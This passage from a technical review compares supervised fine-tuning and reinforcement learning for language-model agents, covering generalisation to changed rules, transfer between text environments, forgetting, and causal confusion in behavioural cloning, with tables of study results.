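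- Equal computation did not mean equal training. RL spends much of its computation on generating rollouts, so by Chu and colleagues' own formula SFT trained on roughly three times as many tokens after the shared start.

Chu and colleagues measured the effect of retries in the text card game. RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt per game, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. Much of RL's advantage in this game therefore depended on practising corrections. To check whether SFT would benefit from the same practice, they also ran SFT on records that included wrong answers and the checking program's replies. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, so a lack of retries can't fully explain SFT's failure.

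### What a fixed prompt teaches

Another possible explanation is that SFT taught the model to ignore the rules. In Chu and colleagues' training data, the prompt states the rule identically in every example, so the statement doesn't help predict the right answer for a particular set of cards. A model that ignores it can therefore reach just as low a cloning loss.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the same card game and with Sokoban. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Sokoban demonstrations came from a search program and covered 3,981 positions on a six-by-six grid with one box. Each prompt contained the current position and named the four moves as up, down, left and right.

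In the tests, the researchers renamed the moves. In one version, they explained in the prompt that 1 means up, 2 means down, 3 means left and 4 means right. Both models solved over 90% of puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. Early in training, both had mostly answered with permitted names, so SFT removed an ability they started with.

Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" environment, in which the prompt asks for numbers but the game accepts only the old words. A model that has lost the ability to play would fail here too, while one that can still play but ignores the instructions would succeed. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, so the models could still play Sokoban well but no longer used the names in the prompt.

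To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied the prompt. For each training example, they replaced the names of the moves with four random words and stated what each word meant, so the model could predict the right answer only by reading the instructions. They also tried adding written reasoning before each answer, and combined the two changes. Their RL baseline used GRPO after ten steps of SFT on examples with reasoning. The table gives Qwen's success rates in Sokoban, with the three sets of new names averaged.

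| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 58% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 67% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped with two-box puzzles and made the model more likely to follow new names. SFT with both changes beat RL in every column.

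This is strong evidence about SFT but weak evidence about exploration, because the RL baseline in Sokoban hardly explored. The model earned a full point only when its move matched the search program's, even if another move was equally good, so RL favoured the demonstrated move much as cloning would have. Llama also learned poorly from RL, solving just 43% of the familiar puzzles afterwards, compared with 99% after SFT with reasoning.

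The card game is a better comparison, because there RL earned its full reward for any correct expression. Here are Qwen's results.

| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 26% |
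| SFT, both | 96% | 93% | 89% | 84% | 29% |
| RL | 93% | 80% | 80% | 69% | 22% |

The column for 11, 12 and 13 shows the rule change that Chu and colleagues used, and varied prompts alone barely helped with it. Varied prompts worked when the new values were small numbers that the model had practised with. When the values went above 10, the model needed written reasoning, presumably because it had to calculate with numbers that never appeared in its training examples. These results support a narrower conclusion than Lin and colleagues' claim that prompt diversity resolves the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Qwen solved only 1% of games in the fake version of the card game, so it had not simply kept using the old rule, whereas Llama solved 68% and had kept using it.

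SFT with both changes also did better than RL on almost all of Llama's card game tests. The exception was games with five cards, where RL solved 37% and SFT 23%.

SFT's advantage is smaller when neither method gets varied prompts. In Sokoban, Qwen followed the new names in 67% of puzzles after RL and 58% after SFT with reasoning, even though RL had done worse on familiar puzzles. RL may therefore do somewhat less damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. A plausible reason is that RL reinforces answers the model already gives, and a model that starts out reading the instructions gives answers that depend on them. However, the reward doesn't directly encourage the model to keep reading them, since the instructions never change during RL either.

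For every method, Lin and colleagues report the version of the model with the best average across the tests. This probably inflates all the results somewhat. It matters most for methods whose performance peaks and then falls, as SFT with answers only did on renamed moves.

### Matching the number of examples

RL also uses many more solutions than SFT in a typical comparison. With GRPO, a model might write eight solutions to each problem, while with SFT it copies only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, measured how much this affects generalisation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, in areas such as science, planning and common sense.

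The researchers took solutions for SFT from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model they had just trained with RL. They then increased the number of examples in stages.

1. One correct solution for each problem that the source model could solve, which gave about 15,000 examples.
2. As many correct solutions per problem as RL had found during training, which gave 39,623.
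3. As many solutions in total as RL had used, right or wrong, which gave 138,264.

| Training | Examples | Average on the twelve benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 138,264 | 43.7 |
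| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT came close to RL with the second stage's 39,623 examples and matched it with the full number. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error, so SFT and RL effectively tied. The standard error also excludes variation between training runs, which Hou and colleagues did not measure.

The improvement could also come from the extra training that a larger dataset involves. Hou and colleagues tested this by repeating smaller datasets until the amount of training was about the same. The models trained on repeated data did worse on the general benchmarks than the one trained on the full dataset, so new solutions helped more than repeated ones.

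Surprisingly, 98,641 wrong solutions did no harm. Hou and colleagues had two language models check samples of them. One rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%. Many solutions apparently contained sound reasoning followed by a slip. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones made no clear difference.

Datasets with more solutions per problem also cover more methods. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in each solution, such as factoring or arguing by symmetry, and found 138 in total. RL's own rollouts covered 137. A dataset with eight solutions per problem from the RL-trained model covered 132, and one with a single solution per problem covered 101. A model trained without the solutions that used rare methods used such methods less often on two general benchmarks and got fewer questions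 right with them. This supports the idea that models transfer rare methods to new subjects, although the experiment measured only the use of these methods, not the effect on overall scores.

Hou and colleagues also prove a version of this idea for a very small transformer. Each question has several right answers, but one of them dominates the demonstrations. Both methods learn to answer the training questions. When a new question allows only one of the rare answers, RL succeeds, while SFT gives the right answer at most half the time. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among the right answers, so RL reinforces them all equally. In the pear kitchen, the model started with a preference for the counter, and the policy gradient strengthened it. A real pretrained model is more like the one in the kitchen, so RL may reinforce its right answers less evenly than in the proof.

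RL also differs in which problems it uses for learning. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, so its training concentrates on problems of intermediate difficulty. Hou and colleagues cite *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, for the argument that this selection accounts for part of RL's advantage. That paper proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap. Hou and colleagues' results fit the argument, since using only the roughly 10,000 problems that RL had solved gave better general scores than using all 15,607.

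### How much do the benchmarks measure reasoning?

Answer format may account for part of the gap between SFT and RL that Hou and colleagues set out to explain. When SFT used only one solution per problem from the RL-trained model, it scored five points below RL on average. About three-quarters of that gap came from two closely related benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. On the other ten benchmarks, RL averaged 44.7 and SFT averaged 43.2.

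MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score roughly 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Even a model that knew nothing would almost never score that low if it gave a clear answer to every question. The trained model probably often wrote its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read, perhaps because it had trained only on mathematics problems with a different answer format.

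An agent that can't express its answer has still failed in practice. But a formatting problem is much easier to fix than poor reasoning, and a few examples in the right format might be enough. Chu and colleagues' navigation test raises a similar issue, because a model that writes "north" when it should write "left" may still have identified the correct direction.

### Copying what RL has found

Both replies to Chu and colleagues rely heavily on training data from models that had already been through RL. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from Qwen3-8B after training it with RL on the same two tasks, generating 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the correct ones. In Hou and colleagues' best dataset, 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model. With the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT scored 36.7, about seven points below RL.

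The size of that difference depends on the student. Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. RL scored 42.5, SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 39.7, and an equal mixture of the two sources scored 42.6. The stronger model's solutions were more useful to this student, possibly because the two models belong to the same family.

These results contradict the claim that imitation can only memorise. Hou and colleagues used the same cloning loss in all their SFT runs, yet the scores ranged from barely better than the untrained model to equal with RL, depending on the training data. RL was still needed to produce the best data. A developer who already has an RL-trained model gains little by copying it into another model of the same size. Cloning is more useful when one RL-trained model can supply data for many students, or when a student is too weak to find successful solutions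 by itself.

Most of the evidence also comes from tasks in which no environment responds to the model's actions. Hou and colleagues' models answer each question in a single response, as do Lin and colleagues' models in the card game, so a clone's earlier actions can't lead it into unfamiliar situations. Sokoban does take several moves, but each prompt shows the whole current position, so the model can choose a good move without knowing how the boxes got there. An agent searching cupboards or editing software has to interpret a longer history that includes its own mistakes.

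Carta and colleagues' clone of their RL agent is the closest text-environment equivalent here to Hou and colleagues' experiment. The clone scored 13 points below the agent with familiar words and 4 points below it with invented ones. Carta and colleagues used a much smaller model and recorded the trained agent's actions rather than everything it had tried during training, so a larger and more varied dataset might have closed the gap.

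In software tasks, cloning can outperform RL by a wide margin, partly because RL has so few successful attempts to learn from, as in Li and colleagues' comparison of SFT with GRPO. When a model rarely succeeds by itself, the result depends more on where its first successes come from than on whether it learns by copying or from reward.

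## Do trained skills carry over to unseen environments?

The comparisons so far tested agents after changing a rule, a few names or the difficulty of a task, but not the whole environment. Two studies from 2026 trained agents by reinforcement learning in one text environment and tested them in others. One found small average gains and the other found mostly losses. Neither trained a cloned agent on the same tasks, so they don't show whether cloned skills transfer worse. Researchers have compared cloning and reinforcement learning directly on forgetting, which is how much of its earlier ability a model loses.

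### Small gains across five environments

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each agent in all five. The table shows the larger model's average scores out of 100.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
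| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

In its training environment, the larger model gained 15 to 65 points and the smaller one 18 to 79. In the other four environments, the larger model gained an average of only 3.44 points and the smaller one 3.32. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since BabyAI has only 90 test tasks and TextCraft 100.

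The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the larger model's score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search box and then picked an item from the wrong category. The agent trained on search questions looked for the key details and found the right product. But the fixed rule described earlier, which buys the first search result, scored 45.6 in the original WebShop study. The test sets differ, but an agent can make a gain of this size without much shopping skill.

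The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop. Training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, which Xi and colleagues attribute to the model's reliance on the list of commands that BabyAI prints. But the same training raised the smaller model's score from 15.3 to 28.4, so transfer depends on the model as well as on the two environments.

Some environments were also harder to transfer to. Averaged over both models, training elsewhere raised scores by 7.5 points in BabyAI and about 5 in WebShop and TextCraft, made no difference in SearchQA, and lowered scores by about a point in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues blame strict checking of commands and sparse feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that words a command wrongly gets no hint about how to fix it. This can't be the whole explanation, because TextCraft, where scores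 rose, also checks commands strictly and rewards only complete success.

### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The score in the first environment fell by only 2 points on average. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

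Training in BabyAI cut the untrained model's WebShop score by 18 points, but barely changed the score of a model already trained in WebShop, which went from 86.5 to 86.4. Later training seems to damage well-practised skills less than weaker ones. One possible reason is that a practised agent gives the right actions probabilities close to 1. If later training lowers an action's logit by 1, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.97, while a probability of 0.3 falls to 0.14.

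Training in one environment first rarely improved performance in a second. Sequential training beat training in the second environment alone in only 5 of the 20 pairs and scored 2.3 points lower on average, although Xi and colleagues write that it does at least as well. The largest gain was in TextCraft, where the score was 86.0 after training in BabyAI, compared with 80.9 without it. The largest drop was in BabyAI, where the score was 75.6 after training in ALFWorld, compared with 88.8 without it.

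In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small benefit from training Qwen3-4B on ordinary ScienceWorld tasks before ALFWorld. The agent solved 86.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.1% without the ScienceWorld training, a difference of two tasks. Training the agent to reach specific situations in ScienceWorld helped more. A program acted at random in ScienceWorld and recorded what it observed, and the agent earned a reward for reaching a situation that produced the same observation. After the same number of training steps on these goals, followed by ALFWorld training, the agent solved 89.4%, nine more tasks than with ALFWorld training alone. Each method was trained only once, but the results suggest that learning to manipulate an environment in many ways may transfer better than learning its standard tasks.

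The order in which an agent trains on two environments can also affect its score in a third. Xi and colleagues' agent scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training in the reverse order. They suggest that BabyAI is the easier place to start because its feedback is more detailed. When they trained agents in all five environments, training in one environment at a time gave about the same results as mixing the tasks.

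### Mostly losses across four environments

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or ScienceWorld. They started from the two models described earlier, model A (after 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop) and model B (after the cloning stage). The table shows success rates after 150 further steps, averaged over several late checkpoints and three training runs.

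| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No further training | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| A | ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% | – |
| A | WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% | – |
| A | Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% | – |
| B | No further training | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| B | ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| B | WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
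| B | Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| B | ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Outside the training environment, 16 of the 18 scores fell, and the average change was a loss of 6 points. The starting scores all correspond to whole numbers of successes in 128 attempts, so each probably has a sampling error of three or four points. Many of model B's losses are no larger than that. But all 12 of its scores fell, across four environments, which is hard to explain by a few starting scores being high by chance.

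### Why do the two studies disagree?

Both studies include WebShop and ALFWorld, so we can compare transfer between these two environments. *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of results, from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Xi and colleagues used. The table gives two starting scores for this model because *TSRL* tested it before training with both a plain prompt and a ReAct prompt, which asks for reasoning before each action.

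| Study and model | WebShop, before and after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld, before and after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 3B | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7B | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, model A | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, model B | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| Fu and colleagues, 7B | 26.4 or 46.2 → 22.0 | 14.8 or 31.2 → 24.2 |

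The choice between Qwen and Llama can't fully explain the disagreement, because ALFWorld training raised the Qwen model's WebShop score in one study and lowered it in another, whichever prompt we use for the comparison.

The starting checkpoints probably matter more. An ordinary instruction-following model can still learn simple habits that help in any text environment, such as writing one valid command at a time and continuing until the task is done. Xi and colleagues started from such models, while Liu and colleagues' models had already had some agent training, so they had fewer of these habits left to learn. Model A had also only just learned to shop, so its fall in WebShop from 34.4% to about 15% is the loss of a new skill, not a failure of transfer. For model B, only Sokoban was unseen, because the cloning data covered the other three environments.

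The metrics and environments differ too. Xi and colleagues count partly suitable purchases in WebShop, whereas Liu and colleagues count only full successes. Much of the average gain Xi and colleagues found also came from BabyAI and TextCraft, which Liu and colleagues don't include. In ALFWorld, which both studies include, Xi and colleagues also found a small average loss. Nobody has tested the effects of these differences separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

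### Rich observations and long plans

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that predict how much an agent's performance drops in other environments, and settled on two. The first is how much text the agent has to process, measured in characters per state. The second is how much planning the tasks need, measured by the average length of model B's attempts, with every failure counted as 50 steps. The last two columns show the change in model B's success rate, in percentage points.

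| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Gain in training environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The two environments with the smallest losses combine long observations with long attempts. WebShop has long observations but shorter attempts, and ALFWorld has short observations. Surface similarity seems to matter less. ALFWorld is much more like ScienceWorld than Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is, yet agents trained in Sokoban kept slightly more of their ScienceWorld ability, with a success rate of 13.0% compared with 10.0% for agents trained in ALFWorld.

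With only four environments, many other pairs of properties would fit equally well. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The planning measure barely separates ALFWorld from ScienceWorld, and it depends on how often model B fails.

Agents may also lose more in other environments because they have learned more in training. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained longer in the two best environments. After 300 steps in Sokoban, model B had gained 68.4 points there and lost an average of 4.7 elsewhere, the same loss as after WebShop training. After 240 steps in ScienceWorld, it had gained 41.8 and lost 4.0. How much the agent learns therefore explains some of the differences but not all of them, because Sokoban training still led to a larger gain than ALFWorld training and a smaller loss elsewhere.

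### Adding irrelevant text

A stronger test is to change only one property of the training environment. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the agent's observations in half of the training attempts and left the tasks, commands and rewards unchanged. In ALFWorld, the agent might read that the wall is blue or that a monitor shows a shopping page. Too little text has no noticeable effect and too much makes the task hard to learn, so they recommend adding more until success in the training environment starts to drop.

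Of the 15 scores in other environments, 11 were higher than with ordinary RL, and the average improvement was 2.8 points. The largest improvement was for model A trained in Sokoban, whose WebShop success rate rose from 15.0% to 24.8%. For model B trained in WebShop, the ALFWorld success rate rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, the only one of the 15 scores to exceed the starting model's. The added text therefore mostly reduced the damage from RL without producing positive transfer.

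Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that richer observations cause better generalisation. But agents trained in ALFWorld benefited least, by 1.9 points on average, compared with 2.9 for Sokoban and 3.7 for WebShop. If richness were the cause, they should have benefited most, since ALFWorld's observations are about half as long as the others'. Variety may matter more than length, because random additions stop the agent from relying on the exact form of an observation. Similarly, the varied prompts in Lin and colleagues' card game and Sokoban experiments stopped models from ignoring the instructions. Adding the same irrelevant sentences to every observation would help separate the two explanations.

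### Does written reasoning help transfer?

Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that wrote actions without any reasoning. In 13 of 17 comparisons, these agents' success rates in other environments were lower than those of agents that reasoned. The average difference across all 17 was 6 points in favour of reasoning. For model B trained in ALFWorld, the success rate in WebShop was 1.0% without reasoning and 30.5% with it.

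Success in the training environment did not follow this pattern. Without reasoning, model B had a success rate of about 75% in Sokoban, compared with 50% with reasoning. But in ALFWorld its success rate was 9.2% without reasoning and 20.0% with it, and it also did worse without reasoning in WebShop and ScienceWorld. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that writes only actions can learn shortcuts specific to its training environment, and that written reasoning makes this less likely. Three of the four comparisons in which reasoning didn't help were tests in Sokoban, so reasoning may be less useful for transfer to a grid puzzle.

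The experiment can't show whether reasoning helps during training or only during the test, because the agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it. The starting models might also have done badly in WebShop without reasoning, but the study reports no scores for them. Switching reasoning on or off only after training would show how much of the gap comes from what the agent learned.

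### Which method forgets more?

Direct comparisons of cloning and RL have mostly measured forgetting on tasks that a model answers in a single response. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained each model on one of three target tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving an arithmetic puzzle. The cloned models learned from correct answers written by a much larger model. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the target task and the average loss on other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. A negative loss means that the model improved on those other tasks.

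| Model and target | Gain, SFT | Loss, SFT | Gain, GRPO | Loss, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

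SFT lowered the models' scores by about 25 points on average, while GRPO lowered them by about half a point. Losses as large as SFT's depend partly on the training settings. Chen and colleagues tested a version of SFT that trained the model on its own correct answers. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the model forgot less but also learned less, even with five times as many passes through the data.

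Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dealt with this problem by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new task and forgetting. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the model got better at the new task with RL, but they fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial forgetting.

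### Why staying close to the starting model helps

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour. When a task has several right answers, RL tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, while cloning moves the model towards the expert's solution, however different that is.

In the kitchen with two pears, for example, the model's first choices had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance in the table is the reverse KL divergence from the starting model, the same measure that on-policy distillation minimises between student and teacher.

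| Policy | Cupboard | Counter | Fridge | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Closest policy that always finds a pear | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| After a long run of the policy gradient | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Exact copy of the expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The closest successful policy never chooses the cupboard and keeps the other two choices in their original ratio of three to one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the policy gradient converges to this policy. Their argument treats each update as keeping the successful samples and refitting the policy to them. In the kitchen, the small gradient steps also strengthen the initial preference for the counter, so the resulting policy is not quite the closest one, but it is still much closer than the clone.

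To test whether distance predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task in which a small network is shown a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. Distance on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. They averaged distance over the starting model's choices, which predicted forgetting slightly better than averaging over the new policy's choices, the method used in the table. In their language-model experiments, distance explained 71% of the variation.

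If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour, cloning should cause little forgetting when the demonstrations are close to what the model already does. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of perfect labels closest to the network's original outputs, and a network that cloned them forgot less than one trained by RL. In the kitchen, the equivalent would be an expert that goes to the counter three times out of four.

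### Is on-policy data enough?

Both studies attribute RL's advantage to on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a method that only copies the model's own fresh successes caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that also learned from failures, but used other models' answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so an explicit penalty for drifting isn't the main cause of RL's advantage.

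The examples don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained it on the correct ones, it forgot little or nothing and learned the target about as well as with ordinary SFT. For models that process images and text, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports that SFT on rollouts from RL also preserves more prior knowledge. As in Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the source of the examples seems to matter more than whether the loss is called SFT or RL.

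Chen and colleagues found that models forgot a lot when they cloned correct answers they had written before training. This fits the distance theory badly, because the target of such cloning is exactly the closest successful policy, so the models should have forgotten very little. They may have overfitted to the particular answers in a fixed dataset and so moved past the target. But Chen and colleagues also report that distance from the starting model didn't always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise finds that distance alone doesn't fully predict it. In that study, a three-billion-parameter model kept more of its internal circuits under RL than under SFT, but learned the new task more slowly.

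On-policy data can also fail to prevent forgetting or poor generalisation. *Denser neq Better* tested on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own attempts with a version of itself as the teacher. The model specialised faster but still forgot earlier abilities, and it sometimes collapsed on unfamiliar tasks. These outcomes therefore depend on the feedback the model receives as well as on whether it learns from its own attempts.

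### Forgetting in text environments

Fu and colleagues directly compared SFT and GRPO on agents. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO in one environment, then continued training it in a second with either SFT on successful demonstrations or more GRPO. The table shows success rates.

| Order of training | First skill, before | First skill, after SFT | First skill, after GRPO | Second skill, after SFT | Second skill, after GRPO |
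|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, then WebShop | 74.4% | 69.3% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 70.0% |
| WebShop, then ALFWorld | 64.3% | 29.4% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

GRPO preserved the first skill almost perfectly in both directions, while SFT lowered performance on it by 5 points in ALFWorld and 35 in WebShop. The average WebShop score, which includes partial credit, fell less, from 77.2 to 58.9, because the cloned agent still bought products that met some of the requirements. SFT also taught the second skill less well, so learning more doesn't explain its extra forgetting. The agents always learned the first skill through GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether a skill learned by cloning would survive equally well.

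Fu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to answer hard questions by searching the web, then tested it on two mathematics competitions. Its average score was 15.0% before training, 15.0% after RL and 10.7% after SFT. After RL, its score fell in one competition and rose in the other, and each competition has only 30 problems, so these results are weak evidence that the pattern holds for larger models.

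These results seem to conflict with the losses that Liu and colleagues found because the two studies mostly measure different things. Fu and colleagues tested whether RL preserves a skill that the agent had practised thoroughly, and their results look much worse for a skill it had never practised. The untrained model succeeded in 7.8% of WebShop tasks with a plain prompt and 19.5% with a ReAct prompt, but in only 2.8% after GRPO in ALFWorld. The WebShop-trained agent still succeeded in 65.0% after the same kind of training. RL spared the practised skill and damaged the unpractised one, as with BabyAI and WebShop in Xi and colleagues' study.

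## Which false cues does behavioural cloning learn?

A clone can predict its expert's actions almost perfectly and still act badly. Learning any cue that predicts the expert's next action lowers the cloning loss, even one the expert ignored. Some of these cues stop working once the agent acts for itself, and others depend on facts that the expert knew but the agent can't see. Most experiments on these problems used simulated cars, robots and video games. Researchers have measured only some of these problems in language models, mostly since 2025.

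### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the road and dashboard, and the other is given the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the one that sees the light learns to brake only when it is on and drives badly. This is causal confusion, in which the clone relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

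Training favours the light because it predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for a pedestrian in 20 consecutive ones, and the light follows the brake by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first braking frame, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after braking, when it is still on. The rule is therefore 99.8% accurate, and it would do equally well on new recordings of the same driver. Learning to recognise pedestrians is much harder and would improve accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On the road, however, the light comes on only if the agent brakes first, so an agent that follows the rule never brakes.

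A clone can drive better with less information because masking the dashboard removes the easy rule. To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave clones the previous action as an extra input in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and a one-legged robot called Hopper, and in three Atari games, where they displayed the previous action as a number on the screen. All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Clones without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other clone but played worse.

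De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it drove worse. It covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other clone.

The proposed cure is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. De Haan and colleagues trained one network with a random subset of its inputs switched off each time, so that it could act on any subset. They then searched for the best subset in one of two ways:

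- They ran the network in the environment with different subsets and compared the total rewards. This found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts.
- They asked the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets disagreed most. In the same two tasks this took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it didn't work in the Atari games.

Comparing rewards worked better overall, but it makes the method no longer pure imitation. Both versions also need separate inputs that can be switched off one at a time. In MountainCar, scrambling the inputs together made the results worse. A text history has no fixed list of inputs, so it's unclear how to apply the method to a language model.

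If the developer already knows which input is misleading, leaving it out is simpler. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, trained a small network to correct a large robot model by copying a human operator's corrections. They prove that if the small network receives the large model's planned movement as input, its task is equivalent to learning the whole movement from scratch, which is too much to learn from a few corrections. They therefore withheld the plan. In a real socket-insertion task, success rose from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data, though this gain comes from the whole method, not only from withholding the plan.

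### Copying the previous action

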